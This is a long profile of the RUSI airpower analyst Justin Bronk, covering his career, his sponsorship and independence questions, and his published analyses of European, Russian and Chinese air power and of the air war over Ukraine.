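# Justin Bronk: airpower analyst at the Royal United Services Institute

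## Who is Justin Bronk, and how did he become an airpower analyst?

Justin Bronk is the Senior Research Fellow for Airpower and Technology at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He also edits its online journal, RUSI Defence Systems. He studies airpower, the use of aircraft, missiles and air defences to achieve military effects. *Justin Bronk*, his RUSI staff profile of September 2026, lists his specialities as modern air combat, Russian and Chinese fast jets and ground-based air defences, the air war over Ukraine, uncrewed combat aircraft and novel weapons.

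Bronk told the Financial Times that governments use airpower so readily because it is "relatively cheap", deploys much faster than an army and delivers great destructive power. RUSI reproduced the remark under the headline *RAF prepares to unleash new stealth fighter* (2018). A modern fighter can still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and air forces keep secret much of the information needed to judge whether it is worth the price. An airpower analyst outside government has to infer from public information what the aircraft could do in a war.

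An exchange in the House of Lords in October 2025 illustrates that reasoning, which a listener can follow and dispute step by step. A peer asked why Britain was developing its own next fighter, through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) with Japan and Italy, instead of waiting for an American one. Part of Bronk's answer, in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025), concerned range. The new American F-47 has a combat radius of roughly 1,000 nautical miles, against 550 to 600 for the F-35, the stealth fighter that Britain already flies. A stealth aircraft has to carry its fuel and weapons internally, so the F-47 will be huge. Maximum take-off weight is one of the best predictors of cost, and Bronk used it to estimate a price of $310 million to $350 million per aircraft and around $200,000 per flying hour. European air forces have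 plenty of runways and places to refuel, and Russia does not pose the long-range threat to aircraft that China does, so they would be paying for range they do not need.

RUSI was founded in 1831 and is a registered charity. Bronk's *Maximising European Combat Air Power* (2015) includes the institute's description of itself as a research-led forum for informing and influencing public debate. RUSI is funded by membership subscriptions, donations, publications and conferences, and says this income preserves its political independence. Any organisation concerned with defence, including an arms manufacturer, can buy a corporate membership. Companies also sponsor individual pieces of research. Eurofighter GmbH, which makes the Typhoon fighter, sponsored Bronk's 2015 report, which was about that aircraft. RUSI prints a notice that the views in such reports are the author's. An analyst there gets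 unusual access to officers, officials and engineers, and some of the organisations he assesses may also be paying his employer.

### A historian's training

Bronk came to the study of combat aircraft through history. He took a BA in History at the University of York and then an MSc in the History of International Relations at the London School of Economics, according to an author note he supplied in 2015. One of his early publications was an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies about the V-bombers, the jets that carried Britain's nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. He worked from Air Ministry and Ministry of Defence files, including papers on the bomber force's readiness. In one footnote he follows the historian's practice of noting a document that an existing account leaves out. He cites a July 1962 letter from David Ormsby-Gore, the ambassador in Washington, to the defence minister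 Peter Thorneycroft, and adds that the historian John Baylis does not mention it.

Bronk's doctoral thesis, "Balancing Imagination and Design in British Combat Aircraft Development", combined history with the study of aircraft. He studied part-time in the Defence Studies Department of King's College London, some of whose staff work at the Defence Academy, where the British armed forces educate officers. The air warfare historian David Jordan is one of them, according to the author note in his *Invented and Predicted Futures*.

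RUSI gives that title and the department but not the year of the PhD, so the date has to be inferred. The author note on Abbey's page for *The Future of NATO Airpower* still describes him as a part-time doctoral candidate, as does the one for *Necessary Heresies* on The Portobello Bookshop's page *Justin Bronk*. A parliamentary witness list from June 2022 has him as "Justin Bronk" next to "Dr Sophy Antrobus". By May 2024 RUSI was writing about the PhD in the past tense. He probably finished between those dates, though a missing "Dr" on a witness list is weak evidence.

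He has returned publicly to the thesis's general subject, how Britain designs combat aircraft. In a comment to The Telegraph, which RUSI reproduced as *The Franco-German threat to a century of British fighter jet engineering* (2018), he said that the F-35 was good for the finances of the manufacturer BAE but "doesn't keep design expertise alive". BAE is a subcontractor on the F-35 because it does not control the aircraft's design or intellectual property. Seven years later, the first reason he gave the Lords for GCAP was also to preserve expertise, because a country that stops giving its designers and integration engineers work will lose them. These public positions may or may not match the thesis's argument.

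### From research analyst to airpower lead

Bronk told the Lords in October 2025 that he had been at RUSI for "about 12 years", which puts his arrival around 2013. In July 2014 he published a commentary on the institute's website, with Elizabeth Quintana and Trevor Taylor, about the decision to fund a new radar for the Typhoon. By April 2015 he was a research analyst in the Military Sciences team and assistant editor of RUSI Defence Systems.

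By September 2017, after about four years at RUSI, Bronk was a research fellow. He told the Defence Committee's *F-35 Procurement* (2017) hearing in the House of Commons that month that he ran the institute's airpower programme. He was still a research fellow in April 2018, but by 15 June 2022 he was a senior research fellow, according to the witness list of the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022).

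It is less certain when Bronk became editor of RUSI Defence Systems. The Cipher Brief's *Justin Bronk*, an undated author note, describes him as editor while he was still a research fellow. It accompanies an article in which he writes of the F-35's entry into British front-line service as still to come. Britain declared the aircraft ready for operations in January 2019, so if the note is as old as the article, he moved up from assistant editor between 2015 and 2018.

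RUSI describes the journal's contents as concise briefings on the strategic, conceptual and acquisition (choosing and buying equipment) problems of the global defence community. The intended readers are analysts and practitioners, the latter being people who plan, buy and operate weapons. The institute publishes guidelines for outside contributors and names Bronk as the journal's key contact, but does not describe his editorial duties further. He wrote for the journal before he became its editor and still does. His role as editor is relevant when weighing the articles he has published there since taking it on.

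### Norway and Ukraine

Alongside his main job at RUSI, Bronk has held academic posts at the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy. He was a "Professor II" there from January 2023 to August 2025 and has been an associate professor since. In Norway, a Professor II is a part-time professor whose main job is elsewhere.

Other people have been slow to drop the title. When the chair of the Lords committee introduced him as Professor Bronk in October 2025, Bronk said that a departmental change in Norway had put him back to associate professor, so "doctor" was right. Lord Soames and Bronk's fellow witness still called him Professor Bronk in the next round of questions. That same month, the online biography *Justin Bronk*, from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, still gave his old rank. So did *Justin Bronk*, a speaker page from the Estonian think tank ICDS, in August 2026. Both texts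 closely follow RUSI's older profile of him, probably because event organisers tend to copy such profiles without checking for a newer one.

Dag Henriksen, the Norwegian academy's head of research and development, shares a book credit with Bronk in LoveReading's *Books By Dag Henriksen, Justin Bronk*. Bronk also sat on a panel at a 2024 conference on artificial intelligence and airpower that the Norwegian Armed Forces put online.

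In May 2024, RUSI's *Professor Justin Bronk* listed him as a member of the editorial board of "Weapons and Equipment", a scientific and technical journal published by the weapons research institute of the Ukrainian armed forces. This appears to be the quarterly whose title the Central Research Institute of Weapons and Military Equipment (2017) translated as *Weapons and Military Equipment*. That quarterly has come out since January 2014 and is on the Ukrainian education ministry's list of recognised scientific publications. By May 2026 RUSI had removed the board membership from his profile, *Justin Bronk*, and it was still absent that September. He may have left the board, or RUSI may only have shortened the text.

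While it lasted, the membership gave him a formal tie to the armed forces of one side in a war he was studying, partly through research in Ukraine. RUSI disclosed the membership. The tie gives readers a reason to look for corroboration where his account of the war depends on Ukrainian officers, though it does not make his findings wrong.

### Evidence to Parliament

Committees of both Houses of Parliament have called Bronk as a witness at least seven times since 2017. He appeared at hearings in 2017 and 2018. UK Parliament's *Justin Bronk* lists two transcripts from 2022, and a separate page, UK Parliament's *Professor Justin Bronk*, lists three more that appeared between June 2023 and November 2025.

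The Defence Committee's 2017 session followed an investigation by The Times into the cost and reliability of the F-35. Two of the newspaper's journalists testified first and drew on Bronk's published work. One cited his example of an American warship with 32 megabits of bandwidth, whose captain feared that the data from F-35 operations would overwhelm it. The journalists put the capacity of Britain's new aircraft carrier at 8 megabits. An MP later asked Bronk whether he accepted the Ministry of Defence's assurance that the carrier's bandwidth would be sufficient for its whole life. He replied that this would be true only if carrier operations were "pretty mundane" compared with what they could be. When an MP asked whether untreated software faults were building up in the F-35 programme, Bronk said that he did not know, and that the Royal Air Force probably knew a good deal about it but was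 not free to say.

On 17 April 2018 he appeared before the same committee for its *Modernising Defence Programme inquiry* (2018), which examined a government review of the armed forces. The ambassadors of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania spoke first that day. Bronk then took questions with Andrew Monaghan, an Oxford specialist on Russia, and Sir Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to NATO, according to the witness list in the Defence Committee's *Beyond 2 per cent*.

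He returned to Parliament twice in June 2022 to give evidence. He appeared at the Lords with Air Marshal Phil Osborn, a former Chief of Defence Intelligence. Thirteen days later he appeared at the Commons with Antrobus, a researcher at King's College London, for the Defence Committee's *Aviation Procurement* (2022). In June 2023 he gave evidence for the same committee's *Armed Forces Readiness* (2023). In March 2024 he spoke at a hearing on GCAP. Shephard Media's *UK GCAP fighter effort can only survive if more funds are allocated* reported warnings from the hearing that the programme would survive only with more money and that Japan might leave if the aircraft came late.

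At the Lords hearing in October 2025, a peer raised the fear that Washington could disable Britain's F-35s remotely. Bronk said that, as far as he had been able to discover, the aircraft has no "hard" kill switch. Building one would be reckless for the Americans, he argued, because an enemy who discovered it could use it against the American fleet. He considered a "soft" version more plausible, in which the United States could cut off the software system that supports maintenance, making the jets very difficult to operate in the medium term.

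He then told the International Relations and Defence Committee that people with this worry were missing the larger problem. He said an American government hostile enough to do this would also withhold munitions, satellite support and help with electronic warfare, and Britain could not fight a serious war without those anyway. He wanted the focus to be on the jobs Europe expects American forces to do, above all suppressing and destroying Russian air defences.

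Seven appearances show that MPs and peers find him useful, but are weaker evidence that he is right. Some of the credit belongs to his employer, because RUSI staff give evidence as part of their work. Malcolm Chalmers, RUSI's deputy director-general, testified to the same Lords committee on the war in Ukraine, as RUSI noted in *House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee* (2024).

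### Working without a security clearance

Bronk began his 2017 evidence to MPs by saying that he did not hold a security clearance. Most of his research came from interviews with aircrew and the officers who manage equipment programmes, visits to air bases, and reading, including public auditors' reports. He warned the MPs that he might lack information on electronic warfare or radar performance.

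So he depends heavily on people who fly and maintain the aircraft being willing to talk to him. RUSI's profiles of him mention no military service, while Antrobus told the 2025 hearing that she had spent 20 years as an air operations officer in the Royal Air Force.

Bronk is a private pilot with more than 300 hours in light aircraft and gliders. By September 2026, RUSI also listed over 40 hours in the back seat of fast jets with 12 air forces. The types include the Typhoon, the French Rafale, the Swedish Gripen, the American F-15 and F-16, and the Soviet-designed MiG-29. His profile four months earlier listed over 30 hours with ten air forces. The increase could reflect new flights or a late update to the profile.

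Bronk's 40 hours of flying with 12 air forces average a little over three hours with each, which is too little to learn to fight in a jet. The flights let him see how crews use their cockpits and sensors, and they are a sign that the air forces trust him enough to take him up. They are also favours from the organisations whose aircraft he assesses.

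## What do his reports say about Western, Russian and Chinese air power?

For *Maximising European Combat Air Power*, his 2015 report on the Eurofighter Typhoon, Bronk interviewed pilots and equipment managers in the British, German and Italian air forces. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the aircraft's manufacturer, Eurofighter GmbH, for sponsoring the report. He thought politicians, journalists and some officers misunderstood the Typhoon, which was about to become the core of four of Europe's five strongest air forces.

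Typhoon pilots wanted modest improvements. The engines were extremely reliable, but small items such as the radios and digital altimeter gave persistent trouble, and working around the faults distracted pilots from fighting. The radar was also poor at identifying distant aircraft. Most rules of engagement require a pilot to identify a target before firing, so without help from other aircraft, a Typhoon pilot had to wait until the target was almost within sight, which wasted the missiles' long range.

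The pilots wanted the small faults fixed, a new radar, and better merging of data from the aircraft's sensors. They thought more powerful engines, extra fuel tanks and changes to the wing could wait. Bronk agreed, because the airframe already performed so well that improving it further would add little for the money.

He also wanted European air forces to fly the Eurofighter together with the F-35. The F-35 can get closer to an enemy undetected and gathers far more information, while the Eurofighter carries more weapons. His evidence came from Red Flag, a large American exercise in which Eurofighters flew with the F-22, an older American stealth fighter. Pilots told him that four Eurofighters gained about as much from flying with two F-22s as with six. If the F-35 has the same effect, a country needs only a few of them. This mattered for Britain, which he expected to have just 12 to 15 F-35s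 ready to fly at any time in a crisis. However, the pilots were describing the F-22 rather than the F-35, and exercises rather than combat. According to UK Defence Journal, he returned to the two aircraft in a later paper, arguing that improving Britain's Eurofighters and F-35s is the quickest way to strengthen NATO's deterrence of Russia.

Several of his findings were unfavourable to the sponsor. He found that the Typhoon's jamming equipment lagged behind that of the Rafale, its French competitor, and he considered the Rafale the more mature aircraft at the time. He blamed the Eurofighter countries for underfunding upgrades and repeatedly changing priorities. But he also wrote that the Typhoon outclassed every fighter in service except the F-22, and that new customers would be buying a "finished product". All his criticisms led him to recommend spending more on the Typhoon, which suited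 the sponsor. The report is good evidence of what pilots disliked about the aircraft, but weaker evidence that it deserved the money more than something else did.

Bronk forecast that the Eurofighter Typhoon would be more than a match for any aircraft it was likely to meet until at least 2025. His forecast assumed it would get a new radar and Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile, both already on order. But he wrote that the Typhoon would need help from specialised aircraft against modern ground-based air defences.

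### How air defences work together

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery uses one radar to search a wide area and a more precise one, the fire control radar, to direct missiles at a target. A command post coordinates the radars and the launchers. In *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems*, Bronk (2020) gives maximum ranges of about 15 km for short-range systems, about 75 km for medium-range systems and 400 km for long-range systems.

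The missiles differ in how much they rely on the battery's radar. With command guidance, the fire control radar tracks the target and the battery steers the missile throughout its flight. The radar has to keep transmitting, which reveals its position and gives the enemy time to jam it. A semi-active missile homes in on radar energy reflected by the target, so the battery only has to illuminate the target near the end of the flight. An active missile carries its own radar and can finish the attack without the battery's.

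The advertised 400 km applies to large, clumsy targets at high altitude, such as tanker aircraft. Radar travels in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves, so a low-flying jet stays below the horizon of a distant radar. An integrated air defence system (IADS) gets round this by linking batteries, aircraft and command posts. Bronk describes an engagement involving two Russian batteries:

1. A medium-range battery near the front detects a low-flying aircraft that is too far away for its own missiles.
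2. It sends the aircraft's track to a long-range battery further back, whose radar cannot detect the aircraft.
3. The long-range battery fires an active missile towards the place where the aircraft should be by then.
4. The missile finds the aircraft with its own radar and attacks it.

The long-range battery needs only a rough aiming point. Bronk gives the example of a missile that starts searching from 100,000 feet (30.5 km), looking straight down with a 60-degree field of view. It would cover a circle on the ground about 35 km wide (2 × 30.5 km × tan 30°), with an area of roughly 970 square kilometres. The angle of descent and the terrain would change this in practice.

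Linking the batteries also causes other problems for the attacker. Every radar in the network becomes dangerous, even if its own battery's missiles are out of range. Individual batteries can keep fighting after the attacker destroys a central command post. Short-range systems placed beside the long-range ones also shoot down missiles aimed at them.

In 2020 Bronk doubted that Russia could make all of this work in real time, because its forces had struggled with data links and had fired on their own side. He updated that view six years later in RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*. Ukrainian sources told him that, since mid-2023, Russian long-range batteries had increasingly coordinated their fire with radar aircraft and, later, fighters. Some had fired at low-flying aircraft that their own fire control radars could not detect. He thinks such shots still rarely hit.

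### Suppressing and destroying them

Air forces can suppress enemy air defences (SEAD) for long enough to fly a mission, or destroy them (DEAD). They would rather fly around a surface-to-air missile battery than do either, but the range and mobility of modern systems make that difficult.

An attacker can fire from beyond the range of an air-defence battery, but the battery may have moved by the time the missile arrives. Bronk estimates that a subsonic cruise missile would take about 30 minutes to cover 400 km, but at the speed he assumes, Mach 0.92 at sea level, it would take about 21. His conclusion still holds, because a modern battery can be ready to move within five minutes of firing. The attacker therefore has to track the battery and send its new position to the missile in flight.

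Jamming can disrupt the radars, but the signal has to suit each one. Specialists first have to record and analyse the radar's transmissions, and start again whenever the defenders change them. A cyber attack usually works only once, since the defenders will then find and repair the flaw.

Stealth shortens the distance at which radar can detect an aircraft. This opens gaps in air defences that the aircraft can use to attack or to locate targets for others. The aircraft can still be detected, and longer-wavelength radars reduce its advantage. Bronk thinks an air force needs stealth, jamming and long-range missiles, and crews who have practised using them together. Only the United States can afford all of this.

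He expected NATO to win such a campaign against Russia eventually, but the forces, most of them American, would take weeks to arrive and then weeks more to wear down the defences. In that time, Russia could seize territory in the Baltic states while NATO's armies fought without their usual air support. He was arguing against the simpler views that stealth fighters would solve the problem and that everywhere within range of Russian missiles was a no-fly zone.

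China's air defence system was less well integrated than Russia's in 2020, but it extended out to sea, on warships and artificial reefs. Bronk pointed out that this looser integration might help China, because an attack on one part would do less damage to the rest. He told The National Interest that February that China would "eventually catch up to and then surpass" Russian missiles and sensors, a remark RUSI reproduced in *Stealth Killer?* (2020).

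### Why China worries him more than Russia

Bronk argues in *The Future of NATO Airpower* (2020) that the growth of Chinese power also affects Europe, because it changes what the United States buys. American planners are preparing for a war across the Pacific, with longer-range aircraft and more automated command. European air forces may eventually reach the current American standard, but by then, according to the publisher's description, the Americans will have moved on. Bronk used the same reasoning when he objected to the F-47 in his evidence to the Lords.

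Phil Clare, a former RAF logistics officer, reviewed the book for the Wavell Room, a British military website. He explains that Bronk gives the allies an expensive choice: they can join the American command system, which means accepting more automation and giving up some national control, or build their own. Clare found the argument very effective. He also approved of Bronk leaving Turkey out of the comparison of medium-sized air forces, because including it would have needed so many qualifications. Yet Clare describes Turkey's air force as the second most capable in NATO on paper, so this is a large omission from a book about whether allies can fight together.

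Bronk (2020) argues in *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* that combat between fighters is mainly a contest over who detects whom first. A fighter's radar is like a torch in a dark room, lighting up whatever the user points it at but also showing everyone else where the user is. Newer radars steer many small beams electronically and keep changing frequency, which makes them much harder to detect.

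China was putting these radars into its fighters, while Russia's main fighters still lacked them. Both countries relied heavily on descendants of the Soviet Su-27, and Bronk judged that China now had the best version. China's PL-15 missile also outranged the American AMRAAM, and its J-20 was the first credible stealth fighter from outside the United States. Russia still led in engines. Bronk thought China's forces were not as good as their equipment, because pilots still trained largely to a script and the services struggled to operate together.

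Bronk could not do fieldwork in Russia or China, and because of the pandemic he did most of his interviews remotely. For technical details he relied a good deal on two specialist authors, Piotr Butowski on Russia and Andreas Rupprecht on China. Still, he expected China to build hundreds of J-20s during the 2020s, and it had done so by the middle of the decade.

In the January 2026 paper, Bronk estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and around 300 in service by mid-2025. Annual output rose from about 20 to about 120. The fleet of J-16s, which are non-stealthy fighters, grew from 90–100 to about 450. He expects China to have around 1,000 J-20s by 2030. Adding 120 a year to the 300 gives 840 at the start of 2030 and 960 at the end, so he seems to assume that production will speed up or that a backlog of finished aircraft will make up the difference.

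These are his best estimates, compiled from open sources. In 2024 and 2025 he also interviewed people at the British, American and Australian schools of advanced fighter tactics, visited air force units in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and drew on data from the Ukrainian armed forces. Much of this information was sensitive, so he used the interviews for background and to check his work, but did not cite them. Readers cannot tell which of his figures the interviews led him to change, though they can compare the figures with other public estimates.

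Fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 provided some evidence from combat. Pakistani pilots flying the J-10CE, a Chinese export fighter, fired export versions of the PL-15 missile and shot down at least one Indian Rafale from long range, which Pakistani officials put at 200 km. Bronk had suggested in 2020 that the J-10C and its successors could become the main threat to Western aircraft outside a war with a great power. The clash was also the closest thing to a test of his Eurofighter forecast, which ran to 2025. One clash involving a different aircraft cannot settle whether the forecast was right, but a cheap Chinese fighter did beat one of Europe's two best fighters that year.

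### How much has the war weakened Russia's air force?

Bronk argues that the war in Ukraine has not made the Russian Aerospace Forces (VKS) less of a threat to NATO. Many policymakers and military observers thought it had, because the VKS had failed to win control of the air and had lost about 130 aeroplanes, counting those badly damaged. Bronk's evidence includes figures for the Su-34, Russia's main tactical strike aircraft.

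Russia had around 130 Su-34s in front-line service when it launched the full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it had lost almost 40 by late 2025. The manufacturer delivered 8 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 12 to 14 in 2024 and 9 in 2025 by the time Bronk was writing, a total of 40 to 42. Another two were due before the end of the year. Production had therefore exceeded losses, as he says, but by so little that a few uncounted losses would reverse the result. It is safer to conclude that the fleet had stayed about the same size. His case that Russia's modern fighter force had grown slightly rests more on the Su-35S and Su-30SM2, of which Russia had lost only about 20 in total.

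Bronk puts at least as much weight on experience. Before the war, most Russian pilots flew relatively little, and the VKS had few good ways to hit moving targets on a battlefield. Its crews have since had almost four years of combat, and Su-34s now drop glide bombs from at least 60 km away. In a war with NATO, these jets could bombard troops at the front without leaving the cover of their own SAMs. Russian SAM crews have also had plenty of practice against Western weapons.

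The evidence is weaker for air-to-air combat. Bronk reports that Russian fighters with long-range missiles had scored only a handful of kills, often against obsolescent Ukrainian aircraft. He still considers Russia's ground-based defences a far greater danger to NATO than its fighters, and he thinks Europe can counter those defences if it buys the right munitions and trains for the task. He writes that the traditional Western advantage in the air is "no longer guaranteed" in the Indo-Pacific.

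### What should Europe do?

In February 2023 Bronk wrote that almost all European air forces, including the RAF, lacked many of the capabilities they would need to win control of the air against Russia. RUSI reproduced the passage under Newsweek's headline *Alarm Raised Over NATO Airpower Weaknesses* (2023). In *Regenerating Warfighting Credibility for European NATO Air Forces*, Bronk rejected the alternative of preparing Europe to fight mainly with artillery, tanks and infantry, because it would require far more people, money and political support than repairing the air forces.

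In April 2025, Bronk and Jack Watling, RUSI's senior research fellow for land warfare, set out a more detailed plan in *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia*. The paper starts from a shortage of suitable weapons. Russian crews have learned to shoot down many of the missiles and glide bombs that NATO would fire at them. Some missiles are better suited to getting through, but two of the main types cost foreign buyers around $3 million each, and no front-line squadron had them yet. Almost all of NATO's aircraft for jamming enemy radars were American.

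RUSI's *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia* recommends that armies help air forces attack Russian air defences. Cheap glide bombs and decoys would force the Russians to switch on their radars and use up interceptors, and rocket artillery would help attack the batteries. Cheap drones would add to these weapons without replacing them. The report also recommends joint exercises, since NATO has no suitable way to practise a campaign on this scale. It calls for new European satellites and jamming equipment to replace what only the Americans now provide.

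Some of the warheads that Bronk and Watling recommend scatter bomblets over an area, and European countries would have to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as Lithuania has, to buy them. That is bound to meet resistance, because governments joined the treaty to prevent unexploded bomblets from killing civilians after a war. They would have to weigh that harm against the military advantage.

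Two months earlier, Bronk had proposed that each European air force concentrate on a few missions that suit its location and aircraft, while allies cover the others. RUSI's *The Case for Greater Mission Specialisation by NATO’s European Air Forces* explains why buying more aircraft that can do every job would not be enough. Pilots need many hours in the air and in simulators to become good enough at each type of mission to survive against Russia, and each mission needs its own stock of expensive munitions. Most countries cannot afford the training and munitions for every mission.

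This is a change of emphasis from 2015, when he urged the Eurofighter countries to make the jet fully capable of attacking ground targets as well as aircraft. The two positions are compatible, because a versatile aircraft does not require every pilot to master every mission. But a country that specialises in other missions has to trust a neighbour to attack air defences, perhaps in a war that the neighbour would rather avoid. Bronk accepts that the plan works only among trusted allies who coordinate closely. The only alternative he considers viable is a huge increase in spending.

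## What did he find out about the air war over Ukraine?

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it had around 300 modern combat aircraft within easy range. Its opening missile strikes destroyed Ukraine's main early-warning radars, hit several long-range SAM batteries and cratered some runways. Analysts, including Bronk, expected Russia to follow these strikes with mass raids on Ukrainian airfields, as air forces normally do. But for four days outside observers saw hardly any Russian jets, and Ukrainian pilots kept flying over their own cities. American officials were also puzzled, according to Reuters' *What happened to Russia's Air Force?* (2022).

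On the fifth day of the war, in RUSI's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Russian Air Force*, Bronk offered three possible reasons why Russia was holding back its air force. Few Russian crews had much practice with guided bombs, and stocks were probably small after years of bombing in Syria. Commanders may also have relied on surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) instead of jets because they doubted that Russian SAM crews could avoid shooting down Russian aircraft. The third reason was that Russian fighter pilots probably flew a little under 100 hours a year, while British and American pilots complain that 180 to 240 hours are barely enough to keep them ready. Bronk saw problems with the first two reasons, because unguided bombs could have wrecked aircraft parked on an airfield and SAM crews could have held their fire at agreed times. In The Times' *Lack of air superiority baffles experts* (2022),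 he admitted that he did not "fully understand" why Russia was holding back.

By 4 March he had gone further, arguing in RUSI Defence Systems that the VKS lacked the institutional capacity to plan, brief and fly complex operations at scale. Three days later, Prospect published the argument for general readers as *Is the Russian Air Force actually incapable of complex operations?* (2022). In such an operation, dozens of aircraft with different jobs fly as one force, and pilots have to hit their targets within seconds of the planned time. Over Syria, Russian pilots had flown alone or in pairs, and occasionally in fours. They trained that way too, and Russia had no exercise like Red Flag.

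He also doubted other people's explanations for why Russia was holding back its jets. Saving them to deter NATO made little sense, because leaving them idle made them look less frightening. A wish to protect expensive aircraft seemed unlikely when Russia was losing hundreds of armoured vehicles and some of its best troops. Nor could it still have been trying to spare civilians, since it was bombarding Kharkiv and Mariupol.

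Finally, Bronk argued that an air force capable of large-scale operations would have beaten Ukraine's few fighters, because doing so should have been easy. This assumed that outsiders could see what the VKS was doing, but they could see very little. He called his explanation tentative and accepted that a sudden start to large-scale operations would disprove it.

### What Ukrainian officers told him

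In September 2022 Bronk still thought the expected campaign had "failed to materialise", as he wrote in *Why Russia failed to dominate the skies over Ukraine*. He revised that view on 7 November in RUSI's *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, written with Watling and Nick Reynolds, a land warfare analyst at the institute. They based it on fieldwork in Ukraine that August and October, interviewing air force officers from the flying and air-defence branches, senior intelligence officers and military scientists, and examining captured Russian weapons.

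According to these officers, the VKS's Su-34s and modern fighters flew around 140 sorties a day from the start (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), reaching up to 300 km inside Ukraine. In the first three days they attacked more than 100 radar sites, bases, munitions stores and SAM positions, mostly along the planned routes of Russian airborne troops.

Ukraine's SAMs could do little at first because Russian jamming and decoys confused their radars, especially north of Kyiv, and many batteries were on the move. Partner states had warned Ukraine in time for it to relocate most of its mobile SAMs shortly before the first missiles landed. This saved the SAMs but left the defence to fighter pilots, who were sometimes outnumbered 15 to 2. Russian fighters could fire active radar-guided missiles from more than 100 km away, often giving the target no warning until the last few seconds. A Ukrainian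 pilot's older missile would miss if the pilot's radar lost the Russian jet even briefly.

The balance then shifted, partly because Russia greatly reduced its jamming after two days. The jamming had also been disrupting Russian troops' radios. Ukrainian crews reset and repaired their radars. By the first week of March, Ukraine's mobile SA-11 launchers, operating alone and appearing without warning, had made medium altitude too dangerous for Russian jets.

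Russian pilots began flying at 500 feet or lower, where radar-guided SAMs have a much shorter range. Ukrainian soldiers had thousands of shoulder-fired missiles that could reach them at that height, and these brought down at least eight jets in a week. Experienced pilots began refusing to cross the lines. From 9 March the VKS sent jets across at night, because most Ukrainian soldiers with these missiles lacked night-vision goggles, but only the Su-34 crews had the equipment and training for it. They could not reliably hit army units in the dark, so they bombed besieged cities. By April the losses had largely ended flights across the front.

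The VKS never found a good way to hunt the mobile SAMs. When a Russian agent reported a battery's position, the information went to Moscow, then to a regional headquarters, and then to a unit that could attack. This took at least 48 hours, so accurate missiles kept hitting places that the batteries had left. In the first week, fewer than a quarter of the daylight strikes from medium altitude involved more than one aircraft, and none involved more than six. Crews seldom went back to targets they had missed.

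Russian fighters did much better. By the autumn the VKS had divided the front into eight zones and was keeping a pair of fighters or interceptors in each, shooting down Ukrainian aircraft from beyond the range of return fire. Bronk and colleagues estimate that this took at least 96 sorties a day, the number needed to field eight pairs and replace them every two hours over 12 hours of daylight (8 × 2 × 6).

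The count of 140 sorties a day is less certain than the order of events. In *Revisiting Russian Air Performance in Ukraine* (2022), a podcast by the military analyst Michael Kofman, Bronk spoke of several hundred a day. The British Ministry of Defence reported up to 300 a day for March, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine air defences supplied by West force drop in Russian aircraft sorties*. The figure of 140 may cover fewer types of aircraft. All three figures far exceed the number of sorties outsiders had noticed at the time.

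### How much of his first account survived

Bronk and his co-authors wrote that early analysis, including his own, had wrongly described a lack of Russian air activity. He told Kofman that he had "put [his] foot in it a bit" with his article about the missing air force. Troops with phones and small drones had filmed the ground war in detail, but jets are much harder to film, and some viral clips of dogfights came from flight simulators.

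The explanation he gave on 4 March held up better. The VKS had flown much more than he thought, but still in very small groups, and it could not keep up a campaign against mobile SAMs. The friendly-fire theory was partly right. Russian forces did struggle to coordinate jets and SAMs, but they had told their SAM crews to assume that anything flying was Russian. This protected the jets but also let Ukraine's TB2 armed drones through for the first three days.

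On the podcast, Watling put more weight on Russia's plan. Russia planned on controlling Ukraine's main cities within ten days, so the VKS mainly had to clear a path for airborne troops, and it cleared one to Hostomel Airport near Kyiv. Ukraine moved troops by rail throughout the first month, and Watling attributed Russia's failure to attack Ukrainian supply lines to planning rather than capability. If he is right, the first days were a poor test of whether the VKS could run a long campaign, because the plan didn't call for one. The following months were a better test, because Russia badly needed to destroy Ukraine's mobile SAMs and fired many missiles at their radars without destroying enough of them.

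### Relying on one side

The researchers interviewed no Russians and acknowledged that their account was incomplete. They kept their sources anonymous and left out much about Ukrainian tactics and losses, so readers cannot compare the two air forces' losses. The officers who credited Ukraine's SAMs with holding off the VKS also wanted the West to send more of them. Bronk knew that Ukraine managed its image. He told Kofman that Ukraine had saved footage of TB2 strikes and released it gradually, so that the drones still seemed effective months later.

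To guard against this, the team interviewed several people from different parts of each service, compared their accounts, and checked them against footage and other public evidence where they could. Ukrainian officers also had little reason to invent the failure of their own air defences in the first days. Their claim that their pilots were outclassed deserves more caution, because it supported the case for Western fighters. Sankaran also judged in *How Ukraine Fought Against Russia's Air War* (2023) that Russia's air attacks had been more accurate than people often realised, and that Ukraine's preparation had limited the damage.

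In autumn 2023 Galamison and Petersen, an American naval officer and a professor at the US Naval War College, published *Failures of the Russian Aerospace Forces in Ukraine*. They called the RUSI report and a later study by Bronk the most thorough so far, but objected that they offered little evidence from Russian-language sources. Their reading of Russian military writing suggests that planners cared most about defending Russia against a massed NATO air attack, and neglected the aircraft and methods needed to suppress an enemy's SAMs. Russia had no fast jet dedicated to jamming enemy radars, and the jamming pods on its fighters seem to protect only the aircraft that carry them. Some Russian experts had pointed out such gaps before the war.

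Bronk had made a shorter version of this argument to Kofman a year earlier, saying that the VKS had little reason to become good at destroying ground-based air defences because it had prepared to fight NATO, which has few of them. He cited no Russian documents for this. The criticism therefore strengthens one part of his explanation and does not contradict his account of what happened.

### What he recommended and what Ukraine got

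Bronk warned mainly that Ukraine's mobile SAM systems would run out of missiles. He told Forces News that Russian sorties would then "come back in again", targeting towns and infrastructure near the front as well as troops. The report recommended sending more Western systems and setting up new production lines for Soviet-designed missiles.

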